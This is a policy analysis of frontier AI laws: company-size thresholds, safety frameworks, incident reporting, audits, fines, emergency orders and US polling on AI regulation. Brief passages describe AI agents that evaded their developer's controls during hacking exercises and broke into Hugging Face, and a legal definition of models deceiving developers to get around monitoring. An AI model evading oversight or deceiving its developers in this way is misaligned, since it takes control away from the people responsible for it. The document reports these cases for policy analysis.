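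The retailer is large under the FRONTIER Act because $400 million a year comes to $1.2 billion over 36 months. The startup's totals are $900 million of revenue and $4.5 billion of spending, enough for the lower tier but not the higher one. The laboratory has spent $6 billion but falls in neither tier because it has no revenue. If it began earning $1.5 million a month from a product, it would become large after 34 months, when its sales passed $50 million, even though its research would be no more dangerous than in the month before.

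The AI Kill Switch Act would probably cover only the giant, because the laboratory and the retailer don't sell their models and the startup's $300 million is below the $500 million threshold.

The laboratory seems the most serious omission. It spends $2 billion a year on AI and presumably poses a greater risk of catastrophe than a retailer that spends a fifth as much, yet both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act put heavier duties on the retailer. Perhaps the drafters wanted to protect companies that have no income yet, but a company that spends $2 billion a year should be able to afford a safety plan. Congress could fix this by removing the revenue test from the lower tier. That tier would still exclude companies that spend less than $1 billion on AI in 36 months.

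### The case for revenue

Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, would rather base thresholds on revenue than on compute or training cost. Perault and Appenzeller, who is one of the firm's investors, write that lawmakers tell them their bills are not aimed at startups. They argue that thresholds based on compute and cost don't reliably exclude startups.

They argue in part that a small company can spend heavily on training. In the later conversation, Appenzeller describes companies of perhaps seven people, most with doctorates in computer science, that put much of their investors' money into computing. Some small teams raise more than $100 million. These companies have no lawyers, so a requirement to write an impact report or hire an outside auditor would slow them down far more than it would Google.

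They also argue that nobody can say what many models cost. Suppose one developer spends $40 million to train a model and another spends $10 million to fine-tune it. The second developer's model cost either $10 million or $50 million, depending on whether the first developer's spending counts. They cite a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models on reasoning written by DeepSeek's own larger model. They estimate that the final training run probably cost less than $1,000. The research that produced the reasoning very likely cost millions, and all of Meta's and DeepSeek's related research might come to about $1 billion. A startup that builds on a published model often can't find out what the original developer spent.

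Appenzeller calls any threshold set at a fixed number of operations "a time bomb", because chips have become about a thousand times faster in ten years. At 40% utilization, a single H100 needs about 7,900 years to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations. If chips became a thousand times faster again, one chip would need about eight years, and a hobbyist with a few dozen chips could cross the threshold in a few months.

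They say revenue comes later, when a company is selling a product and can pay for lawyers and auditors. They think the $5 million threshold in a Colorado proposal would cover many startups. They are more comfortable with the $100 billion in a Texas proposal, and also mention the $550 billion cutoff in a federal bill on competition among online platforms. In the later conversation, they complain that even California's $500 million could catch young companies, since one startup reached $500 million in "annual run rate" in about 15 months.

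That last example is weaker than it sounds because annual run rate usually means the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, whereas California counts revenue from the previous calendar year. A company whose monthly sales rose steadily from nothing to a run rate of $500 million over 15 months would have earned about $317 million in the last 12. To be covered, it would also need to have trained a frontier model, which most startups building on other companies' models have not done.

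The argument about unknown costs works better against a test of what each model cost than against a test of what each company spends. A startup that spends $10 million fine-tuning a free model knows its own spending and doesn't need to know what the original developer paid. The argument about faster chips applies only to compute thresholds. A revenue or spending test would still exempt the hobbyist from the heavier duties, although SB 53's lighter duties depend only on compute and would eventually apply to him.

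The more basic disagreement is about the threshold's purpose. Appenzeller and Perault want to separate companies that can afford to comply from those that can't, and revenue does that reasonably well. Revenue is less useful for finding companies that might build something dangerous, because a laboratory could train the most capable hacking model in the world, keep it in-house and earn nothing. When Appenzeller and Perault wrote, a $100 billion revenue threshold would also have excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, along with any catastrophic risk those companies posed.

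Appenzeller and Perault would not mind this much, because they think the law should regulate harmful uses of AI, not its development. For them, a high revenue threshold limits the damage from laws they would rather not have. A legislator who wants to regulate frontier development can accept their point about startups and still reject a test based only on revenue.

### The California Report's doubts

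After his veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. Their final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025 and advised legislators to match the threshold to their aim. For example, a test of revenue or staff numbers might suit a law meant to protect startups, and a test of dangerous abilities might suit a law against misuse.

It was skeptical of company-level thresholds for AI, and found that generic ones seemed generally undesirable in the current market. Such thresholds might miss small companies that build influential and risky models, and the group gave DeepSeek as an example. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by conventional measures such as the number of employees. The thresholds might also cover large companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

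The laboratory is an example of the first problem, and the retailer is a clear example of the second. But the group was warning against customary business measures that don't reflect how the AI industry works. Its criticism is strongest against staff numbers and total revenue. It is much weaker against AI spending, which is also a property of the company but would distinguish a laboratory from a retailer.

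According to the California Assembly's analysis, SB 53 is meant to implement the group's recommendations, which is a little surprising for a bill with a test of total revenue. The compute threshold removes much of the tension, since a retailer that is only experimenting with AI is unlikely to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also no longer look small by revenue. By Hendrix's account, a $500 million threshold would cover all three. The bill could still miss small, capable developers, but changing the revenue test would not bring in DeepSeek, because its estimated training compute is below 10^26 operations.

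The group also recommended that legislators not use training compute alone, and thought it might work best as a first filter. It found thresholds based on risk tests or on a model's effects promising, but saw practical problems with both. Developers of open-weight models, for instance, may not know how many users they have.

It also warned against laws that let companies decide whether they are covered, because an earlier AI law in New York had met with widespread non-compliance. Revenue is easier to verify than AI spending. A listed company publishes its revenue, and even a private one usually reports it to the tax authorities. AI spending rarely appears as a separate line in published accounts, so a regulator would have to trust the company's figures or have the power to inspect its books.

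### French firms with 49 employees

A threshold can also change how companies behave. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labor rules apply once a firm has 50 employees. For example, the firm must set up a works council and follow a more demanding procedure to dismiss a group of workers.

Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016). They found an unusually large number of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. Some firms apparently stayed small to avoid rules that apply from 50 employees. Using an economic model, they estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 0.9% if wages could adjust freely. Much of the loss arises because productive firms stay small, and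 people they would have hired work for less productive firms instead.

The finding supports a general worry about thresholds, but it is a poor guide to how frontier developers will manage their revenue. A French firm with 49 employees may gain little from hiring one more, and the rules make that employee expensive. An AI company with $480 million in revenue may expect to double its sales within a year. If the heavier duties cost it $5 million a year, avoiding them would mean giving up hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. The company might delay a contract from December to January, but it would be very unlikely to stop growing.

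Companies are more likely to avoid a threshold when they lose little by doing so. A developer whose model would just exceed 10^26 operations can trim the training run by a few percent and lose almost nothing. The retailer could drop below the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold by spending about $70 million less a year on AI, or by classifying some of its engineers' work as something other than AI. AI is a side project for the retailer, unlike for the startup, so a smaller AI budget might be easier for it than new federal duties.

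The French study also had data on enough firms to show a pattern around a single threshold. Only five to ten American companies are at the frontier, so one developer just below a threshold would not prove that it was avoiding the rules. A regulator would have to look for avoidance case by case.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Congress has moved a size threshold in American banking law. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter rules on banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the figure to $250 billion, but allowed the Federal Reserve to keep applying stricter rules to groups with between $100 billion and $250 billion.

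Silicon Valley Bank stood to benefit from the change. Its chief executive had asked Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold, and by the end of 2017 its parent company had just over $50 billion in assets. The parent company's assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to more than $211 billion at the end of 2021. In March 2023, after heavy losses on bonds, the bank suffered a run and failed. It was still below the $250 billion threshold, but the government considered the danger to other banks serious enough to protect all its deposits, even those above the normal insurance limit.

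The Federal Reserve's review, which its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, published that April, first blamed the bank's managers for failing to manage basic risks. It also found that the Fed's own supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew and had not forced it to fix the problems they did find. The review concluded that the Fed's looser rules after 2018 and a change in its supervisory policy had weakened standards and made supervisors less assertive.

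The raised threshold was one cause among several, and nobody can show that the bank would have survived under the old one. Assets also predict the damage from a bank's failure better than revenue predicts the danger of an AI company's models. Still, the case gives some reason to worry about companies just below the top tier, since a regulator may treat them as less important until they fail.

Slow transitions work badly for fast-growing companies. Because the Fed phased in its stricter rules, Silicon Valley Bank would not have faced one of the Fed's stress tests until 2024, about three years after its assets passed $100 billion. AI companies can grow even faster. The FRONTIER Act's monthly calculation would handle such growth better than California's calendar-year calculation, at least for companies that have revenue.

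The bank threshold rose, and officials could only raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, not lower them. But the 2018 law left the Fed some power to apply stricter rules to a bank below $250 billion. The Commerce Department would have no similar power to move a laboratory with $6 billion of spending and no revenue into a higher tier.

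## What a company above the line must do

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and plans to release it in March 2028. The company counts as a large frontier developer under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and the EU presumes that its model poses systemic risk. By then all the duties in the three state laws will apply, including those that Illinois delays until 2028.

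The company can meet most of the three states' requirements with the same work. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard because they are so similar and frontier developers operate in all three states. The EU's rules differ more.

### The safety framework

The company must first write a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 lists ten topics the framework must cover, including which abilities would make a model dangerous, what precautions the company takes against them, how it protects the model's parameters from theft, and how it handles the risks of using its own models internally. The company must publish the framework, comply with it, and review it at least once a year.

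The legislature chose the topics but let each company decide how to address them. One developer could treat a model as dangerous if it gives a novice any real help with a biological weapon, while another could wait until it helps an expert, and both would comply. A developer can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Illinois uses California's list, and New York's is nearly identical. But the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. That difference could matter if a regulator ever challenges a vague framework. New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules under the act, according to Davis Wright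 Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

In all three states, the company may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. It must keep the blacked-out passages for five years, but SB 53 doesn't require it to send them to the state, so officials may see no more than the public does.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires the company to assess and reduce systemic risks, not just describe its approach to them. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. A signatory must finish its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, then give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Maldonado notes that the code concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss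 of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. American definitions of catastrophic risk don't list manipulation.

### Before release

The company must publish a transparency report on the model by the day of release. For an ordinary frontier developer, the report covers little more than contact details, the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A small team could write it in an afternoon. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. The "system card" that developers usually publish with each new model is enough if it contains all this information.

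The company can publish the report when it releases the model, so nobody outside the company has to see the results before customers start using the model. Even an alarming result doesn't prevent the release unless the company's own framework forbids it.

Every three months, a large frontier developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using models that it keeps in-house. California lets the developer choose a different reasonable schedule, but in New York and Illinois the state must agree to the change.

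The EU's requirements before release are broader. Under Article 53, the company must prepare technical documentation for regulators, information for businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of its training data. Article 55 also requires safety evaluations, including attempts to make the model misbehave, and adequate cybersecurity. Signatories of the code also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks, normally before they put the model on the market.

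### Reporting an incident

California, New York and Illinois all define a "critical safety incident" as one of four things:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

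The Hugging Face break-in probably doesn't fit the first three, since nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion. It might fit the fourth, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls during exercises meant to test hacking rather than deception. But they may have been trying to pass the exercises, not to deceive the company. The law would also apply only if OpenAI's research model counted as a frontier model.

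SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the best-known AI incident of the year. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law's bar for reporting as high. In September, Governor Newsom ordered officials to recommend a definition that includes loss-of-control incidents like this one, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

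California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* points out that the law doesn't define that word. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the period can start before the company has decided whether one did. If the June alert that didn't stop OpenAI's tests had concerned a reportable incident, a regulator could argue that the 72 hours began with the alert, whatever the staff on call concluded. In all three states, a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

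The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code gives signatories two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. That last category fits the Hugging Face attack better than anything on the American list does. But the Act's duties fall on companies that put a model on the EU market, and OpenAI never released the main model involved, so it is unclear whether those duties would have applied.

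### Employees who speak up

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against an engineer who reports her concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her boss, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law doesn't mention journalists. To be protected, she needs reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

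These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who finds the same evidence has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A large frontier developer must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to each person who files a report, and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused.

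If the engineer sues, she has to show that her disclosure probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois SB 315) copies the ban on retaliation and the anonymous channel but not the rules about proof and fees. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees have only New York's general labor law. The EU similarly relies on its general whistleblower directive.

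### Audits

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit. Starting in 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, a company must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law and, as Levi and colleagues explain, must describe each deviation and recommend improvements. The auditor also assesses internal controls, including whether the executives responsible for safety have real authority. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is good, so a company that faithfully follows a weak one can get a clean report.

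The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. The auditor sees unredacted material, but the state's emergency management agency and attorney general are entitled only to the redacted report, so they would have to trust that the company had blacked out only what the law allows.

There may also be too few competent auditors. In Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, an Illinois legislator named Didech says he thinks specialist firms and large accounting firms can do the work. Brundage and colleagues are more cautious. They grade audits on four levels of assurance and put the best current practice at the lowest. The top level, at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, isn't yet feasible. Illinois may get its audits on time, but they will probably depend heavily on what the companies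 choose to show the auditors.

Under two California laws that Newsom signed in September 2026, AI auditors must register with the state, and some can apply for official status as independent verification organizations. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, though an audit may reduce the developer's legal liability. In the EU, signatories of the code must, with some exceptions, have independent evaluators test their models.

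### Fines

| Law | Maximum fine | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | Department of Financial Services and state attorney general |
| SB 315 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | State attorney general |
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher | European Commission |

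Sources differ on New York's maximum penalty. The table follows BillTrack50's summary of the amendment, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation and doesn't mention the table's higher figure. Davis Polk explains that the department and the attorney general each enforce certain duties. Illinois can also charge large frontier developers $1,000 a day if they fail to file a statement identifying their owners and contacts, which is required from January 2027.

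For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a $1 million state fine is 0.005% of a year's sales, while the EU's maximum fine is $600 million. The state fine would hardly influence a decision about a major release. A lawsuit could still do damage by making internal documents public or worrying customers, and a company that breaks its framework repeatedly could face several fines. But with fines this small, the states seem to be relying mainly on publicity.

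Under SB 53 and SB 315, smaller frontier developers, even those with no revenue, must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the fines in both laws apply only to large frontier developers.

A company can also be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. A violation is much harder to prove if the company promises to "consider" outside testing than if it promises two outside tests before every release. Publishing the frameworks gives companies a reason to promise more, because customers and journalists can compare them. New York can apply even stronger pressure if its Department of Financial Services writes detailed rules.

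### The FRONTIER Act's ladder

The federal bill would add duties in three steps. This description follows the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, which its sponsor is now rewriting.

Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model and any theft of its parameters as critical safety incidents, whether or not someone is hurt. The Hugging Face attack would therefore be more likely to qualify than under SB 53, though the bill doesn't define loss of control. Unlike California, the federal government could fine even the smallest frontier developer, up to $1 million per violation per day, so a month's delay could cost $30 million.

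A large frontier developer would also need a framework, an annual audit and a registration. It would have to meet these requirements within a year of the bill's enactment or 90 days after it first qualified, whichever was later. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which the state laws don't do. The Under Secretary would also receive unredacted copies of what the company publishes. To register, a privately held company would disclose everyone who owns at least 5% of it. A company that developed, deployed or operated a frontier model without a current registration would face a fine of $10,000 a day. This resembles a licence, but the bill doesn't let the Under Secretary refuse a company because its models are dangerous.

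A very large frontier developer would have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would judge whether the company's plan and precautions are adequate, whereas the annual auditor checks whether the company follows its plan. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the proposed fixes are enough.

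To meet the bill's standard for "adequate", a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people, which is an expected toll of 100 lives, and will probably save 200 lives by speeding up drug research. It passes on a literal reading. Many people would reject that trade, and nobody can estimate either number well. In practice, the verifiers' standards would come from the plans they submit for their licences.

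The bill protects verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, but a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequate. It could keep the licence if it had identified the problem, recommended a proper fix, and been ignored, so verifiers have good reason to put the problems they find in writing.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If the rules took the full 180 days, the duty would start about a year and a half after enactment at the earliest.

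### Emergency orders

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover training, release or in-house use, and it could apply to any frontier developer, including one with no revenue.

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The company first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
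2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with written findings.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with new findings each time.

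If the company waits until the tenth day to request a hearing and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain to issue the final order. The company can't ordinarily challenge a provisional order in court, though it can argue that the law itself is unconstitutional. It can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Violating either kind of order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

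Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. If the developer had already published the model's parameters, an order couldn't recall the copies on other people's computers.

The emergency power also depends on someone noticing the risk in time. OpenAI publicly identified its models as the attackers eight days after the main attack on Hugging Face ended. If the Secretary had found an imminent catastrophic risk, an emergency order could have restricted what the company did next.

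### Who can stop a release

The state laws don't let an official block a model for being too dangerous. If the company in the example finds in March 2028 that its model can help a novice make a pathogen, SB 53 requires it to follow its framework and summarize the finding. If the framework permits the release, California can't use SB 53 to stop it. The company might still be liable under other laws, such as those on negligence.

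The EU has more power, because Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict access to a model, or withdraw it from the market. But a company doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission is likely to use this power after release.

On 18 November 2026 Newsom published recommendations for regulating AI in California. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and release. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Most of these proposals would need new legislation. They would take away much of the freedom that SB 53 leaves to the company, and the state would need to know which standards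 work.

### The record so far

There is little public evidence on how well companies comply. The New York and Illinois laws aren't in force yet, so neither state has a record of compliance or penalties. In California, a published framework proves little, because the legislature found that the major developers were already publishing them before SB 53 required it. Following a framework when doing so is expensive would be better evidence, but outsiders can rarely see whether a company does.

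Incident reports are even harder to count. California keeps them confidential, and its first summary, with the companies' names removed, is due in 2027. According to Mondaq's guide for company lawyers, the state had not yet released its official reporting system in early 2026 and gave developers an interim contact instead.

California doesn't appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. That could mean companies are complying, the state isn't looking hard for violations, or the duties are too loose to break easily. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said in February that it was too soon to judge, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He also said audits, which SB 53 left out, could return under the next governor.

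The EU's record is also short, because the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It can request documents from a company confidentially, so the AI Office could be active even if there are no public cases.

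## What voters of different parties say about regulating large AI companies

Most American voters in both parties want more regulation of AI, and large majorities want safety duties for the most powerful models. It is much less clear whether they want to limit those duties to the largest companies. A voter worried about deepfakes or lost jobs may think the government does too little about AI but have no opinion on frontier models. Another may want safety tests for the most powerful models but see no reason to exempt small developers.

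### More regulation in general

In a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Sixty-eight percent answered "too little" and 8% "too much" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The center uses a probability-based panel, which is usually more reliable than an opt-in panel of people who signed up to take surveys.

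Other polls, using different questions, have also found majority support for regulating AI. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58% of Americans in a nationally representative poll in April 2025 thought the government should strictly regulate AI. In a 2025 poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on American competitiveness in technology, Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed.

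In October 2026 the Associated Press and the research center NORC reported that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

None of this shows that people have frontier laws in mind. When Annenberg asked about AI's effects over the next ten years, 69% expected harm to privacy and data security, 61% to children's safety online and 58% to jobs. A law like California's SB 53 does little about any of these. People who want more regulation for those reasons might be disappointed if their state responded by requiring five companies to publish safety frameworks.

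### Duties for the most powerful models

The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults in June 2026 and found that 89% supported requiring AI companies to disclose the results of safety tests on "their most powerful AI systems" (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). The same share supported independent review of those systems before release, and 80% would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk, a power that goes well beyond anything in the state laws.

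These figures probably overstate how many people have a settled opinion. The disclosure question offered two answers in favor, two against, and no "not sure" option. Verasight let people say they were unsure when it asked who should have the final say if the government and a company disagree about safety. On that question, 35% were unsure, 49% chose the government, and 16% chose the companies.

The AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI safety policy, has polled in the most detail on what developers of frontier models should be required to do. Its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June. Given two options, 78% preferred mandatory safety and security measures for companies' most advanced models, and 8% preferred no regulation. The first option mentioned preventing AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping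 human control, and the second made users solely responsible for illegal activity.

That choice is lopsided because many opponents of new mandates would still hold developers responsible for some harms or ask them to submit to voluntary tests. When the alternative was voluntary government review, 65% chose required review and 22% chose voluntary. Testing the most capable models for national-security risks drew 59% support and 23% opposition. The wording can therefore change support by almost 20 points, though a majority favored oversight in all eight versions.

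For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in panels in July and August 2025 and had them consider arguments for and against regulation. Between 59% and 69% agreed with arguments against it, such as the danger of stifling innovation, but 77% to 84% agreed that preventing harm was better than reacting to it, according to RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025). Seventy-nine percent supported government certification of AI. The certification would check for biased decisions and security flaws, so it could cover a bank's loan software as well as a frontier model.

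The party splits differ a good deal from question to question:

| Poll | Position | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | AI is developing too fast | 64% | About 75% | About 50% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 80% | 58% |
| Eichen and colleagues | Government should strictly regulate AI | 58% | 66% | 54% |
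| Gallup | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | 88% | 79% |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards over no regulation | 78% | 82% | 77% |
| Verasight | Independent review of the most powerful systems | 89% | 91% | 87% |
| Maryland, in RCR Wireless | Government certification of AI | 79% | 81% | 84% |

### Rules for only the largest companies

None of these polls appears to have asked whether safety rules should cover every AI developer or only the largest. The phrase "most powerful AI systems" comes closest, but it describes models rather than companies and doesn't make clear that smaller developers would be exempt. Someone who supports testing the most powerful systems may assume that weaker ones already get some kind of test.

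A July 2026 poll by the MassINC Polling Group found that three-quarters of Massachusetts voters favored a proposed commission to help regulate AI companies, according to GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026). The bill that would create the commission would also require "major AI developers" to write safety frameworks, but support for the commission doesn't show that voters want to leave other developers out.

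Polls show many Americans distrust large technology companies. In a YouGov survey of about 1,200 adults, 71% thought these companies had too much power and 2% too little, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026). The survey was apparently done for the Little Tech Association, whose members are smaller technology firms with an interest in restraining their bigger competitors. In a poll of 2,257 likely voters commissioned by Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, 81% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans agreed that large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025).

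This distrust could help or hurt a law that applies only to large companies. Voters may like putting the burden on OpenAI and Google, but they may also distrust a law that those companies helped write. In the Verasight survey, 43% thought the industry's own proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. Voters could easily view Anthropic's proposal for a revenue and spending threshold with the same suspicion.

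Claims that voters prefer rules for only the largest companies are guesses until a pollster asks voters directly. A pollster could easily do this by describing a safety rule and what it costs to follow, then asking whether it should apply to all AI developers, only to those with more than $500 million in revenue, or to none.

### Experiments with the rule and its sponsor

An ordinary poll shows how many people support a proposal, but not which part of it they like. Researchers can find out with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policies whose features vary at random. If people choose policies with a certain feature more often, the difference estimates how much that feature affects their choices.

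*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in seven countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. The researchers varied the aim of a rule, whether public authorities or the industry would be in charge, and the level at which they would exercise authority. They did not vary the size of the regulated company. The questions were about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so even a strong preference for public control in Britain or Germany would be weak evidence of how people there view duties for frontier developers.

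The AI Policy Institute's survey gives a rougher idea of how much a rule's design affects support. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory standards. This suggests that many people who choose a ban in a poll object to having no rules and would accept milder ones.

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) report a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that has campaigned against federal preemption of state AI laws. Each respondent read about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one randomly chosen position, and said whether it made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Voters in both parties favored candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to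 children. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican-aligned voters were less likely to vote for Republican candidates who supported preemption, while in Democratic states they were more likely to.

Random assignment makes this better evidence than a simple poll, but people are poor judges of what would change their vote, and Toscano and Stone advise treating the answers with some skepticism. Liability for harm to children is also a much more emotional subject than a safety framework.

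When a poll question names a policy's sponsor, the answers can reflect the sponsor's popularity as much as the policy's. Demand Progress (2025) told Democratic respondents that a bill to stop states from regulating AI came mainly from "Donald Trump and some Republicans in Congress", and 61% of them said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who backed such a bill. To separate dislike of the bill from dislike of Trump, the pollster would have had to ask a comparable group without naming him.

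### When the question mentions China

In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI that manages risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten chose the careful approach, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Gallup found about the same share, 80%, with a trade-off question that mentioned slower development but not China. Opponents of regulation often argue that it would let China take the lead in AI. The samples and wording differ too much for a firm comparison, but there is no sign that support collapses when a question mentions competition with China.

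It's easy to agree with the word "careful", though, and it doesn't necessarily mean passing a law. When the same voters were asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress.

Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a majority of voters surveyed preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats were, but more Republicans supported it than opposed it.

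People don't necessarily think they have to choose between slowing AI development and staying ahead of China. In a September 2026 CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, most wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). A politician could cite either finding. If a law visibly delayed an American model while a Chinese competitor moved ahead, some of the law's supporters might well stop supporting it.

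### Whether the parties are moving apart

The party gap is widest when pollsters ask people to judge the current government. Annenberg found a 22-point gap when it asked whether the government has done too little, which is partly a question about the Trump administration. The gaps are smaller on specific safety duties, and Democrats aren't always more supportive. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of each party supported mandatory safety tests before release, while 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported national-security testing of the most capable models.

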